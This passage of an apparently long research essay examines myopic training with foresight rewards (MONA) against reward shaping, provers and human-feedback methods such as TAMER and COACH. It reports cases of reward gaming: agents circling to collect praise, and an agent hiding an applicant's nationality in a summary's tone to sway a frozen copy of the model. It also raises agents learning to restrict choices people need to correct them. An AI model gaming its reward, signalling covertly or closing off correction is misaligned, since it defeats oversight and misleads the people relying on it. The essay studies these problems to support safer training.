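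Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the mistake in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The term left over after the cancellation is the current potential, which stops being zero as soon as the agent begins to learn it. They tested the method on a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an adviser that gave 1 for every move away from it. The agent never settled on the best route, even when they made it explore more.

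Adding back the current potential restored the guarantee, and the agent found the best route despite the bad advice. With good advice, however, it learned more slowly than with none. Behboudian and colleagues explain that steady praise makes this learned potential more and more negative. The agent therefore adds back a lower value than the one that went into its earlier rewards, which counts against the actions the adviser recommends.

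Their own solution leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the value of the advice separately and uses it when choosing actions, but its weight falls to zero during training. This worked with both good and bad advice. But in the four-square test, the best settings removed the advice over 5 episodes when it was bad and over 50 when it was good. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't tell which setting to use.

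Preserving the best policy also does not ensure that an agent will find it in a reasonable time. Forbes and colleagues tested three methods that leave the best policy unchanged, using Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards where agents usually need a bonus for exploring. None of the methods did better than the unmodified bonus. They got better results by changing the bonus only where it would alter which action looks best according to the agent's own estimates of its returns.

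All these methods let actual returns overrule the advice in the end, an option that isn't open to a MONA overseer.

### Shaping with a very poor forecaster

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) showed a small vision-language model pairs of images of a simulated robot arm and asked which image was closer to a goal described in words. They then trained a potential on the answers and kept its value below the reward for reaching the goal.

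The answers were often wrong. The models picked the right image in 75% of comparisons for a task with a microwave, 59% for pressing a button and 48% for opening a drawer. Always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5% on the drawer task. One of the two models chose the second image at least 80% of the time.

Shaping with these potentials still sped up learning on all the tasks, though only slightly where the answers were no better than chance. When Müller and Kudenko instead added the learned scores directly to the task reward, without the subtraction, the agent learned well on some tasks but did badly on three others, including the button. They also replaced the model with a simulated labeller whose accuracy they could set. When every label was wrong, the agent started slowly but still learned to open a door, and it ended up ahead of an agent with no shaping, possibly because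 the misleading potential made it explore more.

We can infer little from these results about how well a vision-language model would oversee one-step training. With such training, an agent whose labels were all wrong would move away from the door handle at every opportunity and receive no signal of the error. The failures with direct scores don't answer this question either, because that agent was still maximising a sum over many steps.

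The theorem's original proof assumes a fixed potential, but Müller and Kudenko keep retraining theirs. Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to changing potentials in 2012, but Bahrpeyma finds that existing theory offers little guidance on how a changing potential interacts with neural networks and with training on stored experience. Müller and Kudenko handle stored experience by recalculating all the stored rewards whenever the potential changes.

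### Blending a forecast with a shorter horizon

Shaping makes poor use of a good forecast. Even with a perfect potential, which would make looking one step ahead enough, ordinary reinforcement learning still works out all the long-term consequences for itself. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore shorten the agent's horizon while they add the forecast. They call the forecast a heuristic, *h*, and choose a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1. The agent then trains on the reward

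r + (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)]

with a discount factor of λγ instead of γ.

At λ = 1, the agent trains on the original task without the forecast. At λ = 0, the discount factor is zero and the reward is r + γE[h(s′)], so the agent does one-step training on a foresight reward. In between, the agent relies partly on the forecast and partly on its own experience. λ is a continuous version of the optimization horizon in Camera Dropbox.

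In the failing build with the mistaken 6, patching now scores

1 + (1 − λ) × 6 + λ × 2 = 7 − 4λ

while finding the cause scores 5 for any λ, because its forecast is correct. The agent patches if λ is below one half and finds the cause if it is above.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the agent's total loss splits into a bias, which comes from solving the blended task instead of the real one, and a regret, which comes from solving the blended task imperfectly. A small λ makes the blended task easier to learn but increases the harm a bad forecast can do. Their method starts with a lower λ and raises it as the agent gains experience, so the forecast's influence fades. This suits someone who wants faster learning, but someone worried about multi-step reward hacks would have to keep λ low and accept the bias.

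In Cheng and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, agents trained with the blend generally learned faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning, while potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping at all. They attribute this partly to shaping changing the size of the rewards, which affected the learning algorithm. For a hopping robot, the best λ was about 0.95, and performance dropped above 0.98. This supports shortening the horizon, but not to a single step, since an agent with λ = 0.95 still looks up to about 20 steps ahead.

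The most useful part of their analysis for an overseer is a condition on the forecast. They call a heuristic improvable if, in every state,

maxₐ E[r + γh(s′)] ≥ h(s)

In words, at least one action must lead to a reward and a next forecast that add up to at least the current state's forecast. The mistaken forecast of 6 fails this test because, after a patch, the agent receives only a reward of 2 and the episode ends. The exact value function of any policy passes, as the first step of the policy improvement proof shows.

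An improvable forecast never exceeds what the agent could achieve in the blended task. This removes the bias from overrated states and leaves only the bias from underrating states along the best policy's path. Overrating any state within reach can lead the agent away from the best policy, whereas underrating a state matters only if the best policy visits it. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend pessimistic forecasts, which stay low where data are scarce.

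Pessimism alone isn't enough. If the forecasts in the failing build are 3 for the start and 2 after either repair, they are improvable, but one-step training still scores patching at 3 and the other repair at 2, so it picks patching. Cheng and colleagues give a similar example with a row of ten squares, where a small reward lies close by on the left but the best policy always goes right, through a penalty. They compared two forecasts, the value functions of a short-sighted policy and of a policy that moved at random. Both were improvable because they were the value functions of real policies, but the random policy earned even less from the starting square. With λ at one half, the agent found the best policy using the random policy's values but not the short-sighted policy's. The random policy sometimes got past the penalty, so its values followed the same trend along the row as the optimal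 ones.

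## Whose future behaviour the forecast should assume

The continuation policy behind a forecast can decide which action scores best, even if nobody states it. In the failing build, suppose that once the agent has found the cause, a skilled engineer takes over and redesigns the faulty module. Finding the cause is then worth 5. If the present agent carries on instead, it wastes the diagnosis, and finding the cause is worth only 1. The patch is worth 3 either way. Two overseers who agree on all the facts can therefore reward different actions if they assume different people or agents will continue the work.

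Most real cases lie in between. If whoever continues the work makes good use of the diagnosis with probability *p*, finding the cause is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, which is more than 3 when *p* is above one half.

The choice of continuation policy matters much less in ordinary reinforcement learning. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that if each action's reward is its exact advantage under any policy, even a poor one, the best policy is the same as in the original task. As with shaping, the assumed policy's effect cancels when the advantages are added up. One-step training never adds them up, so the assumed continuation determines which repair the agent learns.

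### The overseer's own behaviour

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct an approval reward, roughly from safest to least safe. In the first, the overseer predicts how they would complete the task themselves and rewards an action if it would help them do so. The overseer doesn't need to know anything about the agent, and the forecast stays valid as the agent changes.

Assuming that the overseer will take the later actions is one of the safest options because an action then earns reward only to the extent that it would help the overseer reach the goal. For example, an agent would earn no reward for leaving a coded note that only a later copy of itself could use.

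It is also the most restrictive option, because the overseer has to be able to carry out the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably too conservative, since evaluating a plan is easier than devising and executing it. For example, an agent that could run ten thousand tests overnight gets little credit for preparing them if the overseer would have the patience to run only ten.

The opposite problem arises when the overseer is more skilled than the agent. An overseer who is a good engineer scores finding the cause at 5, and the agent learns to do it. At the next step, the overseer's forecasts favour using the diagnosis over ignoring it. If the agent can learn that too, it gets the 5. The policy improvement theorem covers this case, because it assumes that the agent takes the highest-scoring action in every state. If the agent can't carry out the redesign, it gets 1 instead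 of the 3 it would have got by patching.

### The agent's behaviour, and why forecasts go stale

The overseer can instead predict how useful an action will be if the agent itself continues the task, without observing what the agent then does. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right approach in many cases. It gives the agent credit for abilities that the overseer lacks, and they still consider it quite safe because the overseer must see why an action helps before approving it.

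They count the scores in their main experiments as approval of this kind. But scoring test cases for correctness, or loan summaries for mentions of nationality, hardly requires predicting what the agent will do next. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that an overseer can make such predictions well.

The overseer now has to know the agent's strengths and weaknesses. Human trainers seem to take the agent's current behaviour into account without being told to, but it is harder to predict what an agent will do with a diagnosis it has rarely had. If the forecast is right, the agent learns actions that lead to good results given its present abilities. With *p* at 0.2, finding the cause is worth 1.8, and the agent learns to patch.

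That is correct for now, but it leaves the agent with few diagnoses to practise on. The agent improves only if it still occasionally finds the cause while exploring, so that it can learn to use the result. Once *p* exceeds one half, a new forecast will rate finding the cause higher. This is policy iteration again, and it can keep improving the agent long after forecasts based on a fixed expert have stopped helping.

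The drawback is that each forecast becomes outdated as the agent changes. In the logging example, an agent that has learned to add logs and use them has a return of 8. If the overseer still forecasts for the version that ignored logs, it scores adding them at 1 and finding the cause at 5. Further training then makes the agent give up logging, and its return drops from 8 to 5. This doesn't contradict the policy improvement theorem, which guarantees only that the agent does at least as well as the policy assumed in the forecast, in this case the old version.

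MONA lets the overseer take as long as necessary over a forecast, but this is less useful if the agent keeps training in the meantime. If a team spends three months working out what the agent would do with a diagnosis, its forecast will describe an outdated version of the agent. A reward model trained on old ratings has the same problem, because its scores reflect how raters expected an earlier version to behave. Training the agent more slowly between forecasts helps, but it also delays the agent's improvement.

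### Ideal behaviour

An overseer who assumes the best possible continuation can ignore the agent's weaknesses, but has to know the best way to finish the task, which is usually the hardest thing to know. If the forecasts are exact and the agent can learn every step, the agent's policy will be optimal, so no other assumption can give a better result.

A forecast that assumes more skill than the agent has rewards openings that the agent can't follow up. In chess, a sacrifice may win if the next ten moves are perfect and lose otherwise. A forecast that assumes perfect play teaches the agent to make the sacrifice, even if the agent then loses nearly every time. *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015), a paper on training agents using a reference policy, warns of a similar effect. If the learner can't represent the reference policy, forecasts based on it can leave the learner unable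 to account for how its own errors compound.

Assuming ideal behaviour can also hide mistakes. If an ideal engineer can fix the build after any first step, all first steps score almost the same. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about language models that solve maths problems step by step. A very capable model can succeed about as often after a wrong step as after a right one, and a step that only restates the question doesn't change its chances.

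When Setlur and colleagues rewarded agents with the probability that a strong model would go on to solve the problem, the agents learned only to rephrase the question. This was probably partly because ordinary reinforcement learning double-counts plain forecasts. One-step training avoids the double counting, but it still doesn't reward a useful step more than a restatement. A small penalty for each step, like the 0.01 in Camera Dropbox, gives the useful step a higher reward only if the forecasts are accurate enough to show so small a difference.

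### Reference policies and provers

The forecast can also assume that a fixed reference policy, rather than the overseer or the agent in training, will choose the later actions. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) traces this old idea through planning methods that compare candidate moves by continuing each with the same base policy, and through imitation methods that use an expert's values. The overseer has to know how the reference policy behaves, which is easy to find out if it is a model they can run from any step.

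Setlur and colleagues call their reference policy a prover. They reward each step for its progress, meaning how much it changes the prover's chance of reaching the correct answer. This change is the step's advantage under the prover, and the agent receives it on top of the usual reward for a correct final answer. They reject the agent itself as a prover because ordinary reinforcement learning already credits each step with the agent's own advantage, so adding it again changes nothing. This objection doesn't apply to one-step training, where the forecast is the only source of foresight.

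A useful family of provers is "best-of-K", in which the agent makes K attempts to finish the solution and a checker keeps the best one. If the agent succeeds from a given point with probability *q*, and the checker is always right, best-of-K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴷ. For example, if the agent would succeed 10% of the time after one step and 30% of the time after another, best-of-K would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9ᴷ after the first and 1 − 0.7ᴷ after the second.

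| Prover | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself (K = 1) | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Best of 4 | 34% | 76% | 42 points |
| Best of 32 | 97% | almost 100% | 3 points |

The better step ranks higher for every K, so with exact forecasts one-step training would teach the same choice in all three cases. But the cases differ in how much forecasting error they tolerate. An overseer can misjudge each probability by 20 points with best-of-4 without reversing the ranking, while an error of 2 points in each can reverse it with best-of-32.

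Setlur and colleagues derive two conditions for a good prover. Its advantages must vary enough to distinguish between the actions the agent actually takes, and it must not disagree too strongly with the agent's own advantages about which actions are good. In the failing build, the skilled engineer distinguishes the two repairs clearly but ranks them in the opposite order to the present agent, and so would be a poor prover for it. A prover can meet both conditions and still be weaker than the agent.

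The first test of this was a toy task where an agent had to produce a hidden sequence of five numbers. The agent started at a strength of 5, and only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped. Weaker provers rarely completed the sequence even from a good start, and stronger ones completed it from almost anywhere, so in both cases the advantages were close to zero.

They then trained Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on maths problems. When they used the forecasts to guide the smallest model's search for solutions, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The largest model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than when it was its own prover. In reinforcement learning with the two smaller models, adding progress rewards to outcome rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% and cut the data needed to about a sixth. The 2-billion-parameter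 model was the best prover for both.

In these 2024 experiments, the agents overtook their provers within a few training updates, yet forecasts based on the unchanged provers kept helping. Setlur and colleagues could not test a prover that is updated during training, though they expected it to help more. Their agents also received a reward for the correct answer throughout, which could correct a misleading forecast. One-step training has no such correction, so an outdated prover might do much more harm there.

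Later work applies the same idea with a different prover. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) divides a model's reasoning into stretches and measures how much each one improves the answer the same model would give if it had to stop thinking immediately. On five maths benchmarks, this raised one small model's average score from 54.5% to 55.9%, while outcome rewards alone raised it to 55.0%. A second model's average rose from 44.9% to 47.1%, compared with 46.0% for outcome rewards alone.

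These gains are small, although both models had already been through similar training or learned from models that had. Because the same model supplies the answers, the forecast can adjust as the agent changes. But a forecast that assumes no further work will undervalue preparation, such as adding logs to a failing build, which is worth nothing unless someone gets to read them.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) returns to a best-of-4 prover built from a fixed reference model. Such a prover can't help with problems that the reference model never solves, because all four attempts fail. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) still includes progress under a separate reference policy among the methods it compares.

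*Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* suggests a compromise between the reference policy and the learner's own policy by mixing the two. The aim is an agent that can compete with the reference policy and with any single change to its own behaviour. Suppose the forecast for the failing build assumes that the skilled engineer carries on half the time and the agent the other half. If the agent uses a diagnosis well 20% of the time, *p* is 0.6 and finding the cause is worth 3.4, slightly more than the patch.

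All these policies have the same weakness: the agent learns to produce whatever makes the reference policy score well. When Farquhar and colleagues scored loan summaries by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, the agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy through the summary's tone. The maths experiments don't reveal this weakness because they reward correct answers, which is what the designers wanted. They also don't compare continuation policies under one-step training. In Camera Dropbox, Heath proposes such a comparison, using simulated runs that follow either the overseer's policy or the agent's own, but leaves it to future work.

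### Steps as generations

One-step training doesn't bind later steps to the plan that justified the earlier ones. In the comments on the MONA post by Farquhar and colleagues, one reader compares this to an economic model in which each generation maximises only its own utility. A generation can predict that the next one will undo its policies, but it doesn't value the next one's utility for its own sake. Such generations can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would gain if all cooperated but none has a reason to. They may also want to restrict their successors' choices, or to stop those successors from restricting the choices of later generations.

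In reply, another participant hoped for little conflict between the steps, since the overseer is meant to make long-term plans possible, but agreed that a bad enough overseer could cause it. Careful forecasts can also conflict. Suppose one rater assumes that a redesign will follow and rewards finding the cause. At the next step, a second rater assumes that the team will soon replace the whole module and rewards leaving it alone. Each judgment is reasonable given its assumption, but together they teach the agent to find the cause and do nothing with it, for a total of 1. To avoid this, the raters need to assume the same continuation at every step.

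The assumption also affects whether the agent learns to restrict its own later choices. Removing an option never helps an ideal actor, who would have ignored a bad option anyway. But if the forecast assumes that the present agent will be the one acting later, an action that blocks one of its usual mistakes has value. For example, the agent might earn a high score for making the build system reject quick patches. An overseer may welcome that rule and still not want the agent to learn to close off later choices, especially choices that people might need in order to correct it.

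### What to tell a rater

An instruction such as "rate how useful this step is" leaves each rater to assume who will carry out the later steps. If half of them assume a skilled engineer and half assume the present agent, the average score for finding the cause is 3, the same as for the patch. The equal averages make it look as if the raters can't tell which repair is better. Collecting more ratings won't help, because the two groups are answering different questions.

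Farquhar and colleagues' reasons support a simple default, in which raters assume that the agent will carry on and give credit only for later benefits they can explain. Raters then need facts about the agent, such as how often it made good use of a diagnosis in recent runs on other tasks. People should judge what counts as good use, because the measured reward from those runs may include reward earned by hacks. The facts also need updating after each round of training.

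Taken literally, this default holds back an agent that is still learning. If the agent uses a diagnosis well in 2 cases out of 10, finding the cause is worth 1.8 and the patch scores higher. A more generous instruction, modelled on the best-of-4 prover, would be to assume that the agent gets four attempts at the rest of the task and only the best one counts. The chance of good use then rises to 59%, and finding the cause is worth about 3.4. The agent starts to find causes and practises using them, though its returns are lower until it learns to use them well. If it has never used a diagnosis well, four attempts make no difference and the patch still scores higher.

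This instruction applies a result from computed forecasts to human judgment, and people may find it hard to imagine four attempts. It is also unsuitable when a failed attempt would do serious damage. In that case, or when raters can't tell what the agent will do next, it is safer to ask them whether the step would help them finish the job themselves.

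## Human trainers' feedback as a forecast of value

People who train an agent by hand seldom get precise instructions. They watch the agent and press one key to praise it and another to scold it, and the designer of the learning algorithm has to decide what the key presses mean. If praise measures only what an action has just achieved, the agent should maximise total praise over the whole task. But if praise already accounts for the action's later effects, it is a foresight reward, and the agent should take whichever action earns the most praise now. Experiments with human trainers mostly favour treating praise as a foresight reward, but they suggest that praise also depends on the agent's recent behaviour.

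### TAMER

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, treats feedback as an action value. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe how it works. People react a little late, so the algorithm first divides each key press among the agent's recent actions. If it puts the chance at 70% that a press worth +1 refers to the latest action and at 30% that it refers to the one before, it credits them with 0.7 and 0.3. It then fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback for any action in any state, preferably giving more weight to recent presses because trainers' standards drift. Finally, the agent picks

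π(s) = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

TAMER is one-step training, so any foresight has to come from the trainer, as in MONA. But a TAMER trainer responds almost at once and keeps watching what happens. The trainer can therefore praise a good result, but the algorithm credits that praise only to the last few moves.

The method also creates work for the trainer, who has to correct the agent move by move because Ĥ can represent what to do in each state but not the task's goal.

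Knox and Stone reviewed other projects that had trained agents on human praise and found that all of them discounted future praise heavily, a pattern nobody had pointed out before. Discount factors of 0.7 to 0.9 were typical, whereas designers who program a reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so praise one second away counted only 13% as much as immediate praise.

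### The positive-circuits problem

The likely reason is that people praise more than they scold, as Knox and Stone argued in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* in 2012. They counted the feedback from 27 people who had taught agents to play Tetris and 19 who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines a game, yet their trainers gave them more praise than scolding.

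Suppose the task ends when the agent reaches a goal, and the praise ends with it. If the agent can instead walk in a circle that brings more praise than scolding on each lap, its total reward has no limit at a discount factor of 1, and no reward for reaching the goal can match it. Knox and Stone call this the positive-circuits problem. The loop is like the bicycle's, except that here the trainer creates it by being encouraging. Lowering the discount factor slightly isn't enough, because at 0.99 a circuit that earns 0.5 per step is still worth 50.

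One-step training avoids the problem because it never adds up the praise.

Knox and Stone tested this on mountain car, a hill-climbing task in which the car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain speed. They held the 19 trainers' feedback models fixed and used each as the reward for a reinforcement learning agent at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. An episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

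All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at a discount factor of 1, and 18 did at 0.99. With every model, the agent collected more predicted praise per episode at a discount factor of 1 than at 0 but did worse at the task, so the poor performance was not a failure to learn. Knox and Stone watched the agents trained on five of the models, and each was going in circles.

They point out a weakness in this test. The 19 people had trained TAMER agents, which respond only to immediate feedback, and might have given different feedback to an agent that looked further ahead. So in a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each trained an agent that used one of five discount factors from the start. The agent had to reach a goal in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Training stopped after the agent had reached the goal five times or made 300 moves.

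Success again fell as the discount factor rose. The differences between 0 and 0.9 and between 0 and 1 were statistically significant, but the one between 0 and 0.7 was not, with only seven to ten people in each group. The trainers adapted. At 0.99 and 1, most of them punished more than they praised, and one person in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had any effect, but this was seldom enough to eliminate circuits that earned net praise. Of the 42 feedback models, 35 had at least one such circuit, and half of the trainers who mostly punished had created one.

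### Tasks that never end

A far-sighted agent avoids the goal because reaching it ends the praise. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), therefore made the same maze continuous, so an agent that reached the goal went straight back to the start and kept receiving reward. In a task without an end, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so generous praise should no longer make the agent avoid the goal.

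With 107 trainers, success no longer depended much on the discount factor as long as it was below 1. Agents with a discount factor of 0.99 did best, though not significantly. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted agent on live human reward.

Those agents had also learned something about the goal. Knox and Stone started each successfully trained agent from ten squares away from the best route. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from every one of these squares. When an obstacle blocked the best route, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one of 14 agents did so at 0.9, and none did at lower discount factors. One-step training therefore has a disadvantage here, because an agent that has learned only which moves earn praise has nothing to guide it when the praised move is blocked.

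However, the success depended on the maze being tiny. The agent recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times between moves, which no agent could do in a large environment. When Knox and Stone gave it a planner that concentrated on nearby squares, as planners for large tasks do, the median number of moves it took to first reach the goal rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that praise made the squares the agent had already visited look better than those it had never seen, so it stayed near the visited ones.

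In the 2014 article, Knox and Stone also added a pit closer to the start than the goal. Without the pit, a trainer can teach a far-sighted agent to finish a task that ends at the goal by criticizing everything it does, because the criticism stops only when the agent gets there. With the pit, the same feedback sends the agent into the pit. The continuing version of the task again worked better for the agent that recalculated every square, but the pattern was weaker. Knox and Stone recommend one-step learning for current applications and leave far-sighted learning from human reward to research.

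### Praise for improvement

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback however the agent usually behaves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, people gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

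The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The table gives the ratings for the first step of that round, which was the same for everyone.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
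|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The dog had moved only one square, so people were presumably rating where it seemed to be heading. They tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles the advantage under the agent's current policy. To see what this implies, suppose the agent with the failing build can also ignore the error, for a value of 1. Patching is worth 3 and finding the cause 5, as before. The advantages then depend on what the agent almost always does at present:

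| Usual behaviour | Ignore the error | Patch the symptom | Find the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the error | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Patch the symptom | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Find the cause | −4 | −2 | 0 |

A trainer who follows this table praises patching at first, stops once it has become normal, and punishes it once the agent has learned to do better. Animal trainers use similar strategies. Praise fades as the agent improves, which matches earlier observations that trainers give less feedback over time, although fatigue could also explain those observations.

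The dog study supports this account only in part. A dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet these dogs received the lowest average rating. Only the ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from the others. People may have compared the dog's path with the best route and made an exception for a dog that had improved a lot. They may also have been annoyed with a dog that had ignored two rounds of feedback, as it was bound to do. Still, the study shows that the same step can earn praise or punishment depending on what came before it.

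Within each row of the table, the actions are in the right order and the same distance apart, so one-step training on ratings from a single row teaches the agent to find the cause. But a model fitted to stored ratings from different times may combine an early 2 for patching with a later 0 for finding the cause and rank patching higher, even though the overseer made no mistake in either forecast.

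MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure with TAMER on a small wheeled robot. They taught it to stay still near a ball by praising it many times in quick succession, then to drive towards a cylinder when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed still. They praised it once for this, and it drove off. The single instance of praise was weaker than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the predicted feedback for staying.

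### COACH and its guarantees

Many reinforcement learning programs are "actor-critics", in which one part chooses the actions and another estimates their advantages. MacGlashan and colleagues let a person take over the estimating. Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), changes the policy after each action by

Δθ = αf ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is the step size, *f* is the feedback, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. The update therefore makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent trying some actions more often than others.

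Averaged over the agent's choices in a state, the update is proportional to the sum of *f* ∇π(s, a) over all actions. Since the action probabilities always add up to 1, the ∇π terms add up to zero, so adding the same amount of praise to every action doesn't change the average update. By a standard theorem, the updates lead to a local optimum of the expected return if the feedback equals, on average, the action's value under the agent's current policy minus any amount that is the same for all actions in that state. The advantage meets this condition.

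In this basic form, COACH is one-step training on a forecast that assumes the agent itself will choose the later actions. The guarantee holds only if that forecast is right and changes whenever the agent's policy does. MacGlashan and colleagues note that a trainer would have to look inside the agent to know its policy, and in practice can only estimate it by watching the agent act.

The version they ran on the robot is no longer strictly one-step, because feedback also affects earlier actions, with less effect the longer ago they happened. The effect halves about every half second for ordinary praise but takes nearly four minutes to halve for a special +4 reward, and each behaviour took less than two minutes to train. When the trainer led the robot to the cylinder with a ball and then gave it +4, almost everything it had done in the session became more likely. The robot learned the whole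 route this way, and ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a multi-step reward hack in the same way.

COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried to teach, while TAMER learned three and failed at the two that combined several parts. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the strategies COACH was built for, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the methods would work with untrained people.

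Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH ignores the discount factor, so it can end up with a worse policy when people rate only immediate results. Their variant, E-COACH, gives every earlier action in the episode the same credit for a piece of feedback, but discounts feedback more the later it comes. They prove that E-COACH converges for three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward, a 1 or 0 for whether the action was right, and the advantage under the current policy.

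In any later state, the advantages of the agent's own choices average to zero, so passing them back to earlier actions changes nothing on average. One-step training and ordinary reinforcement learning therefore push the policy in the same direction when the advantages are exact and current. When the advantages contain errors, the two methods differ, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an early action with any overrated action that it makes possible.

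All three proofs require perfectly consistent feedback for every action in every state, which people don't give. The proof for right-or-wrong feedback also assumes a run that never ends, so the 1s keep adding up. If the episode instead stops at a goal 19 steps away, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gets a discounted return of about 17 by going straight there. It gets almost 50 by repeatedly stepping off the route (reward 0) and back onto it (reward 1). The positive-circuits problem therefore still arises when the trainer never praises a wrong move.

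### Preferences as judgments of regret

Many systems learn from comparisons instead of scores. People watch two short segments of behaviour and say which is better, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices. Designers usually assume that people prefer the segment with the larger partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the segment and so includes no forecast of what happens afterwards.

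Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question this. They imagine one car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the larger partial return, because only the scrape has cost anything so far, but most people would surely prefer the second. The researchers propose that people compare regret, which is how far the choices in a segment fall short of the best possible ones:

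regret = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V\* and Q\* are the state and action values under the best policy, so regret is the negative of the sum of the optimal advantages. The smaller a segment's regret, the more likely people are to choose it. If the other segment's regret is larger by Δ, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−Δ).

In the failing build, suppose a rater sees only the first step of each repair. The partial-return model compares the rewards earned so far, 1 for patching and 0 for finding the cause, and gives a 27% chance that the rater prefers finding the cause. The regret model compares their regrets, 2 for patching and 0 for finding the cause, and gives an 88% chance.

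Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to policies that better matched people's preferences. This is direct evidence that people's comparisons include a forecast, but it comes from one small world where every action had a predictable result, so it can't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes. Buying a lottery ticket that wins, for example, is a bad decision with a good outcome. A foresight reward needs a judgment of the decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either, depending on their training and how the interface poses the question.

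The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise the best action, which is less likely in fields they know little about. It measures behaviour against the best possible policy, as in the bottom row of the advantage table, rather than against what the agent usually does. Comparing two actions in the same state largely avoids the conflict between these baselines, because finding the cause beats patching by 2 in every row.

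### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, it learns an estimate of the optimal advantage, which developers then use as a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

Using the exact optimal advantage as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. This is true for any discount factor, because the best action in each state scores 0 and every other action scores less. Running ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward wastes effort, since the agent could pick the highest-scoring action straight away.

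A learned estimate is more dangerous because the data can't determine its baseline. Raters compare segments of equal length, so adding the same constant to the score of every step leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Suppose the right move should score 0 and a pointless one −0.2. If the constant happens to be 0.5, they score 0.5 and 0.3, and an agent that adds up its scores gains by never finishing. If the constant is −0.5, they score −0.5 and −0.7, and the agent loses least by finishing as soon as possible, even by failing. With one-step training, the agent makes the right move in both cases.

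Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences in 90 small grid worlds. In 75 of 1,080 runs, adding up the learned scores led to different performance from choosing the highest one. In 73 of those 75, the researchers could predict which method would do better from whether it was best to finish the task and whether the agent could gain by going round a loop. A partial remedy is to extend the segments past the end of the task with steps that have a reward of 0, which pulls the best score in each state towards zero.

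### What raters of language models take into account

Developers often train chatbots on human comparisons between two replies, adjusting the model so that each reply scores highly on its own. In a conversation with several turns, this sets the discount factor between turns to 0. Knox and colleagues consider that choice unexplained if the score is a reward, but correct if it is an optimal advantage, because the rater has then already accounted for the rest of the conversation. Under the second interpretation, ordinary chatbot training is one-step training on human foresight rewards, where each step is a whole reply. The talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* hypothesizes that raters of language models do judge regret.

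The success of chatbots trained on human feedback can't confirm that the feedback forecasts value, since both interpretations lead to the same calculations when each segment is a single reply. These chatbots tend to serve the current turn at the expense of the conversation, which is some evidence against the forecast interpretation. If raters fully allowed for later turns, scoring replies one at a time would not have this effect.

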